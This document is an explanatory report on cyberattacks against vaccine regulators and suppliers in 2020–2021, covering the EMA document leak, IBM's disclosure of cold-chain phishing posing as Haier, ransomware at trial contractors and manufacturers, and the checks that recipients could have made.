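# Attacks on vaccine regulators and supply chains, and what they mean for AI evaluators and suppliers

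## Who holds a vaccine developer's secrets besides the developer

In 2020 and 2021, hackers attacked the companies and universities developing the first COVID-19 vaccines, and other organisations that held something a developer owned or depended on. These organisations included the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the European Union, and companies that help keep vaccines cold on the way to patients.

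A third party is an organisation other than the developer that holds the developer's data, goods or access rights (e.g. accounts that open the developer's systems). In late 2020, someone took documents about the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine from a server at the European Medicines Agency (EMA). The two companies said that "no systems have been breached" on their side, according to *Vaccine documents hacked at EU medicines agency* (Kemp and Hennop, 2020). Outsiders had therefore obtained the companies' documents even though, as far as the companies knew, their own security had held. The vaccine cases also offer a comparison for AI evaluators, which are bodies outside an AI developer that test its models for dangerous capabilities, weaknesses or compliance.

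### From the laboratory to the factory

The Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine is a convenient example because it was the first COVID-19 vaccine the EU authorised. The German company BioNTech developed it with the American company Pfizer under the code name BNT162b2, and its brand name is Comirnaty.

During laboratory research, the secrets are the vaccine's design and the unpublished experiments that suggest it will work. The third party at this stage is often a university. The University of Oxford, for example, developed a competing vaccine with AstraZeneca, and in such partnerships the university's computers hold part of what a rival would want. Regulators also learn about vaccines early. By 29 September 2020, EMA had been in contact with the developers of 39 potential COVID-19 vaccines, according to its *COVID-19* log of updates.

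Trials in people bring in many more organisations. To run a trial in the EU, a developer applies to the national authority of each country concerned, and EMA's *Authorisation of medicines* says that EMA has no role in granting permission. Several national agencies may therefore hold the trial plans before EMA receives any results. The trial of BNT162b2 had more than 44,000 participants, according to BioNTech's chief executive in Pharmaceutical Technology. Hospitals see the participants, and developers commonly pay contractors to recruit them, collect their records or run the databases. These contractors can hold health records, unpublished results and, while the trial is running, the list of who received the vaccine and who a placebo.

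The manufacturing specification is another secret. It sets out the ingredients, the production steps and the limits that each batch must meet in testing. Pfizer had its own plant at Puurs in Belgium, but a developer without enough capacity must share the specification with a contract manufacturer, a company that makes all or part of the product for it. Regulators care a great deal about this document. Noël Wathion, EMA's deputy executive director at the time, writes in *EMA's response to the COVID-19 pandemic* (2023) that EMA's experts wanted assurance that larger-scale production would cause no problems and that every batch would match the quality shown to be safe and effective in the trials. A competitor that already understands a vaccine's design could still learn a good deal from a specification that meets these requirements.

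### The regulator

EMA in effect decides whether a medicine is good enough for the European market. Its human medicines committee, the CHMP, assesses the company's application and recommends approval or refusal. The European Commission then issues the authorisation, which covers the whole European Economic Area.

The application describes the product in great detail. According to EMA, it covers the medicine's chemical and physical properties, its stability and purity, how it works, the benefits and side effects observed in patients, compliance with manufacturing standards, and the plan for managing risks after approval. Most of the evidence comes from studies that the developer paid for. The application is attractive to a thief because the company has already gathered the material, organised it and explained it for expert readers.

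EMA also produces its own confidential material. The CHMP sends the company questions and can raise "major objections", which prevent authorisation unless the company resolves them. An objection may concern the trials, side effects or manufacturing. The list of open objections shows how close a vaccine is to approval. Out of context, it can also look like a list of defects, although regulators routinely raise doubts and get answers to them.

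Many people outside EMA's offices take part in this work. The committee appoints two of its members, from different countries, to lead separate assessments, and each forms a team at a national agency. Peer reviewers check both assessments, and the remaining members comment on them with colleagues in their own countries. EMA also discusses current assessments with regulators elsewhere, such as the US Food and Drug Administration. According to Wathion, EMA began a pilot in December 2020 that let the World Health Organization and regulators from Australia, Canada, Japan and Switzerland take part in its evaluations. Anyone judging how well a regulator protects a file has to consider these readers too, because a poorly secured account at a national agency could expose some of the same material.

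EMA holds the files of competing companies at the same time mainly because every developer that wants EU-wide authorisation must send its data there. In November 2020, EMA and the heads of the national agencies encouraged COVID-19 vaccine developers to take this route. During the pandemic, the files also arrived early and close together. A company normally submits everything at once in a formal application, but in a rolling review, which EMA describes as a tool for public health emergencies, the committee examines data as they arrive from ongoing studies. EMA opened rolling reviews for four rival vaccines between 1 October and 1 December 2020. The Danish Medicines Agency's *EMA starts rolling review of corona vaccine from Janssen* (2020) lists their makers as AstraZeneca, BioNTech with Pfizer, Moderna and Janssen. In March 2021, EMA opened another for Sputnik V, from a Russian state research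 centre.

The Commission first approved the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine under a conditional marketing authorisation. EMA's *Conditional marketing authorisation* describes this as approval for an unmet medical need on less comprehensive data than usual, if the available data indicate that the benefits outweigh the risks. The company must supply the fuller data later. Until then, it must renew the approval every year, as EMA noted when it recommended standard authorisations for two of the vaccines.

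EMA keeps some of its information secret only temporarily. It published its assessment report on Comirnaty on 23 December 2020, two days after the authorisation, and the full clinical data on Moderna's vaccine the following March. Stolen trial results therefore lose much of their value as secrets within months. But EMA does not routinely publish staff emails, so outsiders have no official copy to compare with a leaked one.

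### Buyers and the cold chain

Governments ordered vaccines before regulators had approved them. Medical Xpress (2020) reported that the EU had ordered 300 million doses of the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine by the time it was approved. At two doses each, that was enough for 150 million of the bloc's nearly 450 million inhabitants. The size of the order was public, but buyers also hold details that rarely reach the press, such as prices, delivery schedules and agreements with other suppliers. National health authorities also hold vaccination plans, because each country decides who receives an authorised vaccine and in what order.

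Doses then travel through the cold chain, the refrigerated storage and transport that keeps a vaccine usable from factory to clinic. Carriers, warehouse operators and makers of refrigeration equipment do this work, supported in poorer countries by aid bodies such as Gavi, an international vaccine alliance, and UNICEF, the UN children's fund. These organisations seldom need to know how a vaccine works, but they hold delivery schedules, the goods themselves and logins to the systems partners use to book and track shipments. The attackers in a campaign disclosed by IBM (2020) were trying to collect such logins. Clinics, the last stop in the chain, hold doses and the records of the people who receive them.

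### Four aims of an attack

An attacker may want to steal knowledge, for example to develop or produce a vaccine faster. In July 2020, British, American and Canadian agencies accused a Russian group of targeting vaccine developers to steal such knowledge. The US National Security Agency (NSA) thought the hackers meant to speed up Russia's own vaccine, not to sabotage anyone else's, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Officials accuse the Kremlin of cyberattacks on COVID-19 vaccine-related targets* (2020). University laboratories, trial contractors and contract manufacturers each hold part of this knowledge, while the regulator holds the most orderly collection of it.

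A rival state or competing supplier might also want to learn a government's or buyer's plans, such as how many doses a country expects, when they will arrive, or which vaccine will win approval first. Buyers and cold-chain organisations know the quantities and dates, and EMA knows how the reviews are going.

An attacker can disrupt vaccine delivery without any interest in secrets, by halting a production line, redirecting a shipment or letting a warehouse grow warm. This makes contract manufacturers and the cold chain the natural targets. A stolen password for a shipping system allows both reading and interference, so investigators cannot tell from the theft alone which the thief intended.

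The last aim is to damage trust. EMA's *COVID-19* review of its first pandemic year notes that new vaccines make a difference only if uptake is high, so an attacker who lowers confidence can reduce the number of vaccinations without tampering with any doses. Wathion thinks that hesitancy worsened during the pandemic, possibly in part because people believed that developers had moved too fast. The regulator is the most useful third party to attack for this purpose, because the public relies on its judgement and an attacker can make its internal doubts look like concealment. EMA later reported that the people who leaked its emails had first manipulated some of them "in a way which could undermine trust in vaccines". Attacks on trial contractors can also damage trust, because volunteers expect their health records to stay private.

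The pairings below follow from what each organisation holds and not from a count of actual attacks.

| Third party | What it holds | Aims that access to it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| University laboratory | Vaccine designs, unpublished experiments | Stealing knowledge |
| Trial contractor or hospital | Trial data, participants' health records | Stealing knowledge; damaging trust |
| Contract manufacturer | Manufacturing specifications, batch results, production schedules, doses | Stealing knowledge; disrupting delivery |
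| EMA and national agencies | Competing developers' files, regulators' objections, review timetables | Stealing knowledge; learning plans; damaging trust |
| Government or other buyer | Purchase volumes, prices, delivery dates | Learning plans |
| Cold-chain firm or aid body | Delivery schedules, login rights, doses | Learning plans; disrupting delivery |

One theft can serve more than one aim. The EMA documents would have interested a competitor in their original form, and whoever put them online used them to undermine public confidence. The thieves may not have planned the leak from the start.

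### Terms for describing an attack

Phishing uses deceptive messages to get people to give up login details or run harmful software. In spear-phishing, the attacker picks the recipients and makes the message appear to come from a person or organisation they know or trust, as Chemistry World explained in its report on the July 2020 accusations. Two-step verification, which requires a second proof besides the password, such as a code from a registered phone, is a partial defence. It stops a thief who has only the password, but not one who also obtains the second proof.

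In a hack-and-leak operation, attackers steal documents and publish them to influence opinion or harm the victim. If they alter the documents or add fakes before release, the result is a tainted leak, a term from Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto.

Attribution is a judgement about who carried out an attack, together with the evidence and confidence behind it. In July 2020, for example, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and its American and Canadian counterparts published a joint advisory about a group known as APT29 or Cozy Bear (NCSC, 2020). The British agency judged that members of the group "almost certainly operate as part of Russian intelligence services", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *UK says Russian hackers attacked COVID-19 vaccine research firms*. *Coronavirus*, a news report of the time, puts this certainty at more than 95%. The agencies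 were more guarded about motive, calling it "highly likely" that the group wanted to steal information and intellectual property. A spokesman for the Russian president denied any involvement. Such an attribution covers only the attacks it describes, so the advisory is not evidence about who entered EMA's systems later that year.

### Timeline, 2020–2021

- May 2020: The FBI and the US Department of Homeland Security accuse Chinese hackers of targeting vaccine research.
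- 16 July 2020: British, American and Canadian agencies publish their advisory on APT29.
- 1 October 2020: EMA opens its first rolling review of a COVID-19 vaccine, the one from AstraZeneca and Oxford.
- 6 October 2020: EMA opens the rolling review of the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine.
- 16 November 2020: EMA opens the rolling review of Moderna's vaccine.
- 30 November 2020: BioNTech submits its formal application to EMA.
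- 1 December 2020: EMA opens the rolling review of Janssen's vaccine.
- 3 December 2020: IBM discloses the phishing campaign against the cold chain.
- 9 December 2020: EMA discloses that it has suffered a cyberattack, and Pfizer and BioNTech confirm that the intruders reached their documents.
- 21 December 2020: EMA recommends the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine and the European Commission authorises it.
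- 6 January 2021: The Commission authorises Moderna's vaccine.
- 12 January 2021: Oakes (2021), in *Documents leaked to the internet in wake of EMA cyberattack*, reports EMA's confirmation that some of the stolen documents are online.
- Later in January 2021: EMA announces that the perpetrators manipulated some of the leaked emails.
- 29 January 2021: The Commission authorises the AstraZeneca vaccine.
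- 4 March 2021: EMA opens the rolling review of Sputnik V.

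## Recognising and judging the phishing of the vaccine cold chain

On 3 December 2020, IBM disclosed a phishing campaign against the vaccine cold chain. According to X-Force, the company's security research team, the campaign had begun that September. Each message looked like a routine business enquiry with an attachment.

### How the emails worked

The attackers posed as an executive of Haier Biomedical, a Chinese company that makes refrigerators for vaccines and biological samples. According to IBM, Haier is reputedly the only company in the world that provides a complete cold chain. It was also an approved supplier to the Cold Chain Equipment Optimization Platform (CCEOP), a programme that Gavi, UNICEF and other partners launched in 2015 to strengthen vaccine supply chains. A firm that sold parts or services for vaccine refrigerators had good reason to welcome an email from Haier. The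 job in the signature also fitted the email's subject, which explained why this person was writing.

The emails asked for quotations under the CCEOP. Melissa Frydrych-Dean, one of the IBM researchers, told Dark Reading (2020) that every recipient got the same text. The supposed executive wrote that Haier intended to order from the recipient's company. He set conditions, including advance payments for certain refrigeration units and verification by UNICEF. Sales staff tend to answer such requests quickly because they may bring in money. The conditions made the order look like ordinary procurement for an aid programme, and the mention of UNICEF suggested that a reputable organisation would be checking it.

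The attackers also got the technical details right, so someone who knew the equipment would have found no obvious mistake. They referred to a solar-powered vaccine refrigerator and an ice-lined refrigerator from Haier's real product range. IBM analyst Claire Zaboeva said they had researched the correct make, model and pricing, according to Insurance Journal's *IBM Warns COVID Vaccine ‘Cold Chain’ Process Has Been Targeted by Hackers* (2020).

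The attachment was a web page saved as an HTML file, with a name such as "RFQ – UNICEF CCEOP and vaccine project" (RFQ stands for request for quotation) or "Draft Contract". When the recipient opened it, a blurred document appeared behind a login window. In the files that IBM found later, the window already contained the recipient's email address. The blur suggested that there was a real document to read, and the address made the window look like part of a system that recognised the user. Anyone who typed in a password sent it to a server that the attackers controlled.

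The false login page opened on the recipient's own computer. Phishers often host such a page on a website instead, where security researchers or police can find it and have it taken down. The attackers still needed servers to receive the passwords, and IBM published the servers' addresses.

Press accounts differ on whether the attachment also carried malware. A New York Times report in The Japan Times (2020) described a draft contract containing malware that would give the attackers access to the network. Frydrych-Dean told Dark Reading that IBM had observed no malware and that the files only collected logins. Her account is more reliable because her team had examined the files. If the files only collected logins, a virus scan could come back clean while the attackers still held a working password, so the victim has to change the password and check how the account has been used.

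### Who received them, and what they could give an attacker

By early December, IBM had counted at least ten targeted organisations. It said the campaign spanned six countries and named Germany, Italy, South Korea, the Czech Republic and Taiwan. The attackers wrote mainly to executives in sales, procurement, IT and finance, who could plausibly deal with a quotation and often have access to commercial information. In some organisations they also targeted the help and support pages.

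IBM named only one target, the European Commission's Directorate-General for Taxation and Customs Union. The directorate confirmed that it knew the campaign had targeted it and said it had taken steps to mitigate the attack (Satter, 2020). It deals with the customs authorities of all 27 EU countries. *COVID-19 vaccine distribution effort targeted by hackers* (Bajak, 2020) reports that the directorate had been revising import and export rules for the vaccines, and that Zaboeva thought it would be a gold mine for hackers seeking a way into partner organisations. A national customs officer would have little reason to doubt a message from a real Commission account.

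The Japan Times reported that UNICEF was probably also a target. The UNICEF spokeswoman it quoted said only that IBM had alerted UNICEF and that UNICEF had warned its supply networks, which does not establish that its staff received the emails. The newspaper found no indication that the attackers were targeting Pfizer or Moderna.

A solar-panel maker could be a useful target for someone interested in vaccines, because clinics without reliable electricity can keep vaccines in solar-powered refrigerators. A company that supplies the panels may know which programmes are buying them, how many they need and where the equipment is going. IBM suggested that an attacker could steal the technology, or steal vaccine shipping containers and sell them on the black market.

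Dry ice keeps goods very cold in transit, and the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine had to stay at about −70 °C. IBM's list included petrochemical companies because dry ice can be a by-product of their work. An attacker could learn from a dry-ice producer's order book who was preparing to ship very cold goods, in what quantities and when. An attacker interested in disruption could also work out which supplier's failure would delay the most shipments. IBM does not report what information the targeted firms held, so these are inferences from their line of business.

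Some targets were useful mainly because of their customers. One was a German website developer whose clients included drug manufacturers, biotechnology firms and container-transport companies. With a login from the developer, the attackers could have written to those clients under a name they trusted. Small suppliers may also be easier to break into. Bajak reports that Marene Allison, then head of information security at Johnson & Johnson, told a conference on the day of IBM's disclosure that the large vaccine developers had strong defences but that some third parties might not.

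### What IBM added in April 2021

Soon after the December report, X-Force found a very similar email to a German pharmaceutical and bioscience company that was involved in vaccine production and appeared to be a client of one of the original targets. Following this connection, the team found 50 more files tied to emails that targeted 44 companies in 14 countries, as Frydrych-Dean and Zaboeva report in *The COVID-19 vaccine’s global cold chain continues to be a target*. The new files shared some servers with the earlier ones and appeared to display the same blurred document, so IBM treated them as one campaign. IBM does not say whether the 44 companies include the ten or so from December, so adding the two numbers could count some companies twice.

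In December the campaign had looked like an attack on the suppliers of one aid programme. The update described a wider campaign against the movement and storage of vaccines in general, in the Americas and Africa as well as Europe and Asia. IBM's researchers now thought the attackers had targeted at least eight transport organisations in Italy, South Korea, Japan, Colombia and the United States. They also listed medical manufacturers, pharmaceutical firms, six IT and electronics organisations, and European ministries responsible for transport, public health and trade in special goods. One recipient was the head of a "department of prevention" in a major central European country. The recipients also had a wider range of jobs, from people who handle quotations to chief executives, human resources officers and heads of plant engineering.

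The update made the campaign look larger without extending its dates. IBM found that the attackers had sent the emails between 7 and 9 September 2020, months before regulators approved any of the vaccines that the cold chain would carry. IBM describes no later wave of emails, despite the update's title. A company that read about the campaign in April 2021 was therefore learning about emails sent seven months earlier.

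### Whether the attackers obtained any logins

Neither IBM report identifies a stolen login. In December, IBM wrote that it was unclear whether the campaign had succeeded. In April, the company did not say whether anyone had opened the attachments, according to Bloomberg's *IBM Uncovers More Attacks Against COVID-19 Vaccine Supply Chain* (2021). The files show where a password would go, but only the victims' records or the attackers' servers would show whether anyone had typed one in.

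CBS News' *Hackers are attacking the COVID-19 vaccine supply chain* makes a stronger claim. It paraphrases Nick Rossmann, IBM's head of threat intelligence, as saying that at least some recipients fell for the scam, and it describes the hackers stealing credentials once inside a network. It also says it is unclear whether the hackers breached any systems. The article quotes Rossmann directly on how good the quotation looked and how the PDF then asked for a password. A recipient who "fell for" the email may have opened the attachment and stopped there. Without a named victim or a written finding from IBM, the claim is too weak to count as evidence of a theft.

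### Was it a state?

IBM did not firmly attribute the campaign to anyone, but wrote in December that it had "the potential hallmarks of nation-state tradecraft", and gave three main reasons. The attackers had chosen their targets precisely and understood how the cold chain worked. Criminals would be unlikely to put so much effort into so many connected organisations without a clear way to make money from it. A government would badly want early knowledge of how vaccines were being bought and moved.

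The phishing was only partly precise. The attackers knew that solar panels and dry ice belong in a cold chain, and they chose a company whose name people in the trade would recognise. But they sent everyone the same text, and some recipients, such as web-hosting companies and online pharmacies, had only a loose connection with vaccine refrigeration. The product details show effort, but someone with a catalogue and a price list could have assembled them. The login window, which filled in the victim's email address automatically, was not a sign of a state either, because a later commercial phishing kit called Sneaky 2FA did the same, according to CircleID, an internet industry website.

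Joe Slowik, a researcher at the security firm DomainTools, doubted that vaccines were the target. He told Reuters that IBM had probably found one part of a much wider campaign that might have had another focus. The server names on IBM's lists are compatible with this, since they imitate email and router administration, though attackers might choose dull names whatever their target. The 50 files that IBM found later count somewhat against Slowik's view, because the campaign still impersonated Haier and concerned cold-chain equipment. Emails from the same servers about unrelated business would have supported him, but IBM reported none.

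The argument about money is the weakest of the three. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the New York Times that he suspected preparation for ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's systems and demand payment. He saw "no intelligence advantage in spying on a refrigerator". Carl Wearn of Mimecast, an email security company, also expected criminals to use stolen logins for ransomware, and thought that less skilled attackers would look for intellectual property to sell. A simpler possibility is invoice fraud, in which someone who controls a finance director's mailbox sends customers invoices with new bank details. Criminals were exploiting interest in the vaccines at the time. US prosecutors had seized two websites impersonating real biotechnology companies, according to The Record's *Scammers Are Trying To Capitalize on the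 Race To Deliver COVID-19 Vaccines*.

The main reason to suspect espionage is that the recipients included public bodies. Customs officials and health ministries are less obvious targets for invoice fraud than companies, but they know a great deal about how vaccines will enter a country. Frydrych-Dean and Zaboeva list what a spy might have wanted, including negotiations over advance purchases, distribution timetables, customs documents and the technical requirements for warehouses. Governments were competing for scarce doses, and this information could have helped one of them buy or deliver vaccines sooner. Lewis's remark about refrigerators overlooks the value of such information.

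Some outside experts the New York Times consulted doubted that China was responsible, because they thought Chinese hackers would be unlikely to impersonate an executive of a major Chinese company. In the newspaper's view, that left Russia and North Korea as the leading suspects. But the impersonation is weak evidence against Chinese involvement. Haier was the natural company to impersonate for anyone who wanted to deceive cold-chain suppliers, and a Chinese group might have chosen it to turn suspicion elsewhere.

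The attackers may also have been preparing to disrupt the cold chain. Rossmann told CBS that hackers could shut down a company's systems or spoil vaccines in refrigeration units, and that damage to even a small percentage of doses could weaken trust in the whole system. But a sales manager's email password does not normally give access to refrigeration controls. The attackers would have had to move from the mailbox to a system that did, and IBM reports no sign that they tried.

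An attack in November 2026 left stronger evidence of disruption. Hackers struck a company that supplied refrigeration equipment to the French Blood Establishment, which collects and distributes blood in France. Help Net Security's *Cyberattack hits French blood banks* (2026) reports that temperature and defrost thresholds in the cold rooms of three blood banks then changed to very high values. Alarms alerted the staff, who saved the blood by moving it to refrigerators with no network connection, a spokeswoman said in *French blood banks hit alongside cyberattack on European supermarkets* (2026). Investigators did not know who was responsible, but the altered settings showed that someone had interfered with the equipment and not just read about it.

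What the intruders did after obtaining a login would have been the best guide to their purpose in the Haier case too.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Intruders search for purchase plans, customs files or delivery timetables and stay quiet for months; the same servers appear in known state operations |
| Preparation for disruption | Intruders look for refrigeration controls, shipping systems or backups; they alter settings or plant destructive software |
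| Crime | Invoices with changed bank details, a ransom demand or logins for sale; the same servers collect passwords through emails unrelated to vaccines |

Even this evidence might not settle who was behind the campaign. Criminals can sell a login to a government, and state hackers can demand a ransom as cover or for the money. The New York Times noted that Russian or North Korean government operations are sometimes hard to distinguish from those hackers run for private gain.

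Later accounts sounded more certain than the original report, although IBM had no new evidence of the sender's identity. In April, Frydrych-Dean and Zaboeva wrote that there was still no clear attribution and that competition over vaccines made a state operation more likely. Rossmann told CBS that the operation "has the hallmarks of nation-state activity", without the word "potential". Bloomberg reported that IBM had earlier believed an unspecified state was behind the campaign. A state operation is a reasonable hypothesis, and espionage explains the government targets better than the alternatives, but the published evidence does not rule out criminals.

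### The US government alert

On the day IBM published its first report, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a two-paragraph alert, *IBM Releases Report on Cyber Actors Targeting the COVID-19 Vaccine Supply Chain* (2020). The alert summarises the false requests for quotations and encourages organisations in Operation Warp Speed, the US vaccine programme, and organisations that store or transport vaccines to read IBM's report. It also refers them to CISA's general advice on email security. In a separate statement, the agency's coronavirus strategist, Josh Corman, urged companies to strengthen their defences, "particularly in cold storage operation".

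CISA's alert gave IBM's warning a wider audience but added no technical findings and no view on who sent the emails. It is therefore not a second source for the attribution. It also came almost three months after the emails, too late to stop recipients from opening them.

### Checks a recipient could have made

IBM's recommendations include two-step verification, staff training, tighter access controls and an incident response plan. IBM gives no prices, so the costs below are rough judgements for a medium-sized firm with its own IT staff.

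| Check | What it could have revealed or prevented | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ask whether the order makes sense for this firm | A web-hosting company has no obvious reason to quote for work on vaccine refrigerators | A few minutes |
| Contact Haier or UNICEF through details already on file | Whether the order existed | Under an hour of work; perhaps a day or two of delay |
| Look at the file type and what it demands | A "PDF" that was really a web page and wanted a password | Seconds per message; an hour or so of training per employee each year |
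| Hold back HTML attachments at the mail server | The login window would not have reached the recipient | A few hours to set up; regular staff time to release genuine files |
| Require two-step verification | A password alone would not have opened the account | Weeks of rollout; devices or licences, and help for users who lose them |
| Search old emails and network records for IBM's indicators | Whether the email had arrived and whether anyone's computer had contacted the servers | A few hours, if the firm has kept records for long enough |

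Calling Haier on a known number would have been the best check for the effort. The firm could not have relied on replying to the email to ask whether it was genuine, because the reply might have gone to the attackers. The firm also had a polite reason to call UNICEF, because the false order made the deal conditional on UNICEF's verification. Calling slows replies to real customers, so a firm might reserve it for first-time orders and for any message that leads to a request for a password.

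Checking whether the request made sense would have helped some recipients more than others. A solar-panel maker could reasonably expect an enquiry about a solar-powered refrigerator, so it also needed a rule that staff never enter an email password to open a supplier's document, however plausible the request. Rossmann told CBS that a PDF from a supplier does not typically require such a password.

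Two-step verification would probably have kept these attackers out, since IBM describes the files as collecting only a user ID and password. CircleID's *A DNS Investigation into Mamba, the Latest AitM Phishing Player* describes a newer kit that gets past one-time codes and app notifications by placing the attacker between the user and the real login page. Physical security keys that respond only to the genuine site resist this method, but the firm has to buy them, hand them out and replace lost ones.

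Firms could search for IBM's indicators only after 3 December. The indicators included server addresses and digital fingerprints of the attachments, and IBM published more in April. A firm therefore needed records going back three months to use the first list and seven months to use the second. If the search found that a computer had contacted one of the servers, the firm would have had to reset that user's password, end open sessions, check the mailbox for new forwarding rules and warn the partners the account had written to. That could take several days of specialist work.

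## Finding the weak points among manufacturers, trial contractors and university laboratories

IBM did not establish whether the September 2020 phishing attacks on the vaccine cold chain had captured any passwords. Attacks on other organisations that vaccine developers relied on had confirmed effects. Criminals published the files of drug trial volunteers, and manufacturers closed plants while they dealt with intrusions.

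The table covers seven cases, each with a different weak point. The published accounts do not establish how the attackers got in. In the last two cases, one security company is the only source for the attackers' identity.

| Organisation and date | Connection with COVID-19 vaccines | Route in | What the attackers took or stopped | Who was blamed, and on what evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammersmith Medicines Research, London; 14 March 2020 | On standby to run early trials | Undisclosed; outsiders suggested a remote-access server or a shared data centre | Records of more than 2,300 past volunteers; systems back the same day | Maze, a criminal group, which claimed the attack |
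| eResearchTechnology, Philadelphia; 20 September 2020 | Software for the firm helping to manage AstraZeneca's trial | Unknown | Some trials slowed for about two weeks; no known theft | Nobody named; ransomware suggests criminals |
| Dr Reddy's, Hyderabad; 22 October 2020 | Indian trial partner for Sputnik V | Unknown | Some plants closed temporarily; recovery unfinished after six days | Nobody named; the company confirmed ransomware |
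| Americold, United States; 16 November 2020 | Cold storage, with vaccine distribution in prospect | Unknown | Phones, email, stock control and orders disrupted, for how long is unclear; personal data possibly taken | Nobody named; the company's lawyers confirmed ransomware |
| Fareva, France; mid-December 2020 | Due to fill vials for CureVac | Unknown | Production reportedly halted, for how long is unclear | Nobody named |
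| Oxford's Division of Structural Biology; mid-February 2021 | Basic coronavirus research | Unknown | Access to controls for laboratory equipment; no effect on clinical research | Criminals in South America (**one company's claim**: Hold Security) |
| Serum Institute and Bharat Biotech, India; reported 1 March 2021 | Manufacturers of vaccines already in use | Weak web servers (**one company's claim**: Cyfirma) | No confirmed break-in or theft | APT10, a Chinese state-backed group (**one company's claim**: Cyfirma) |

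### Old records at a trial contractor

Hammersmith Medicines Research (HMR) runs early trials of drugs and vaccines. It had tested an Ebola vaccine, and in March 2020 it was standing by to test vaccines against the new coronavirus. On Saturday 14 March, its IT staff discovered a cyber attack in progress, halted it, and restored its computer systems and email by the end of the day, according to Computer Weekly's *Cyber gangsters hit UK medical firm poised for work on coronavirus*. Malcolm Boyce, the managing director, said there had been "no downtime".

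The attackers had nevertheless copied files before the staff stopped them, as HMR acknowledged in a statement quoted by Security Affairs. The attackers belonged to Maze, a criminal group that published its victims' data if they refused to pay. Good backups let a company restore encrypted files without paying for the key, but they don't stop attackers from publishing what they have copied. HMR refused to pay. On 21 March, three days after promising to leave medical organisations alone during the pandemic, Maze put the records of more than 2,300 former volunteers online. It took the files down after Computer Weekly reported on them, but by then others could have copied them.

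HMR thought the records were 8 to 20 years old. They included medical questionnaires, passports, driving licences and national insurance numbers, and at least one of the passports was still valid. An assessor who asked only what HMR would receive for a future vaccine trial would have missed these records. Their age also made it harder to warn people. Boyce said that most of the samples Maze had sent him concerned young travellers from Australia and South Africa whom the company would not know how to contact. Dissent (2020) writes in *Update to Maze's ransomware attack on Hammersmith Medicines Research*, a post on DataBreaches.net, that HMR did notify volunteers whose data it knew the attackers had accessed, although this was "not an easy task".

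HMR did not disclose how Maze got in, but outside experts offered two informed guesses. Troy Mursch of the security firm Bad Packets found that HMR had used a Fortinet VPN server, a gateway for remote staff, which may have had a known flaw. Brett Callow of Emsisoft, another security firm, noticed that Maze had first attributed the files to a different company, and wondered whether the group had broken into a data centre that failed to separate its customers' networks. If Callow was right, HMR's own defences had little to do with the theft. An assessor should therefore also ask a contractor who hosts its data and who else uses the same host.

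### Software that hundreds of trials shared

eResearchTechnology (ERT) sold software for running clinical trials. On 20 September 2020, ransomware locked its employees out of their data. The company called in security experts and notified the FBI, according to Bitdefender, and it took its systems offline. The attack became public only on 3 October, when the New York Times reported it. By then some trials had been running slowly for two weeks, and researchers were tracking patients with pen and paper, according to the extract in Information Security Buzz. The newspaper put the number of trials that used the software in the hundreds.

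ERT's customers included IQVIA, a contract research organisation that was helping to manage AstraZeneca's vaccine trial, and the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb, which was leading work on a rapid COVID-19 test. SiliconANGLE (2020) reported that the attack had delayed trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, but Engadget wrote that it was unclear whether the malware had affected any COVID-19 trials. Engadget's account fits the companies' statements better. IQVIA and Bristol Myers Squibb both said that backups had limited the effect. Pfizer and Johnson & Johnson said the attack had not affected their trials, according to Threatpost's *COVID-19 Clinical Trials Slowed After Ransomware Attack*. HIPAA Journal found it unclear whether the attack had affected AstraZeneca's trial. The companies all had an interest in sounding reassuring, but no account identifies a vaccine trial that lost time.

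As far as the reports show, AstraZeneca's exposure to ERT came through IQVIA. A developer that listed only the firms it had contracts with could have missed ERT, even though trial staff depended on its software every day. IQVIA said it did not know of any trial data being stolen. The harm came from losing access to the software, and would have been much the same if ERT had held no confidential information.

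### Factories and warehouses that needed their networks

Dr Reddy's Laboratories, a large Indian drug company, detected a cyberattack early on 22 October 2020, just after it had received approval to run a phase 2/3 trial of Sputnik V in India. It isolated all its data centre services. Sources told The Hindu that it also temporarily shut some production facilities as a precaution. ThePrint's *Dr Reddy’s hit by cyberattack days after India approves trial* reported that the company had closed all its plants worldwide. The Hindu's narrower account is safer to rely on because the newspaper repeated it six days later, when it reported the company's update.

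The chief information officer, Mukesh Rathi, had expected all services to be back within 24 hours. On 28 October, the company confirmed that the attack involved ransomware and said it was still restoring its applications and data, according to The Hindu. It had not yet determined whether the attackers had taken personal information. Preparations for the trial continued. In a press release of 29 October, Dr. Reddy's (2020) announced a partnership with an Indian government body that would help the company find trial centres for Sputnik V. The attack closed plants but caused no known delay to the vaccine.

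The timing of the attack alone is poor evidence that the motive was connected with Sputnik V, and the company blamed nobody in its statements. Dr Reddy's was also a major producer of generic medicines, and it had recently launched two drugs for treating COVID-19, as the law firm Willkie (2020) noted. Any extortionist could see that a stoppage would be expensive for the company.

Americold's network connected its warehouses with their customers. An attack on 16 November 2020 disrupted phones, email, inventory management and order fulfilment at the company, which ran 183 temperature-controlled warehouses, according to a BleepingComputer report excerpted in *Cold storage giant Americold hit by cyberattack, services impacted* (Dissent, 2020). A warehouse hit this way may keep its goods cold but be unable to ship them, because staff need the stock records to find and release the right pallets.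 Americold mainly handled food, and Threatpost described it as integral to the US food supply and, soon, to vaccine distribution. The attack probably didn't delay the first US vaccine deliveries, because they began about a month later.

Americold told investors about the attack on the day it discovered it, in a filing reproduced by Board Cybersecurity's *2020-11-16 AMERICOLD REALTY TRUST Cybersecurity Incident* (2020). People whose data may have been exposed waited longer for a full answer. King & Spalding's *Data Security Incident* (2021), a letter from the company's lawyers to the attorney general of Maine, says that Americold shut down its systems to contain the ransomware and restored them from backups. The company offered identity monitoring to its US staff on 29 December but did not finish checking the affected files for personal information until about 19 February, three months after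 the attack. It found data on 147 residents of Maine alone.

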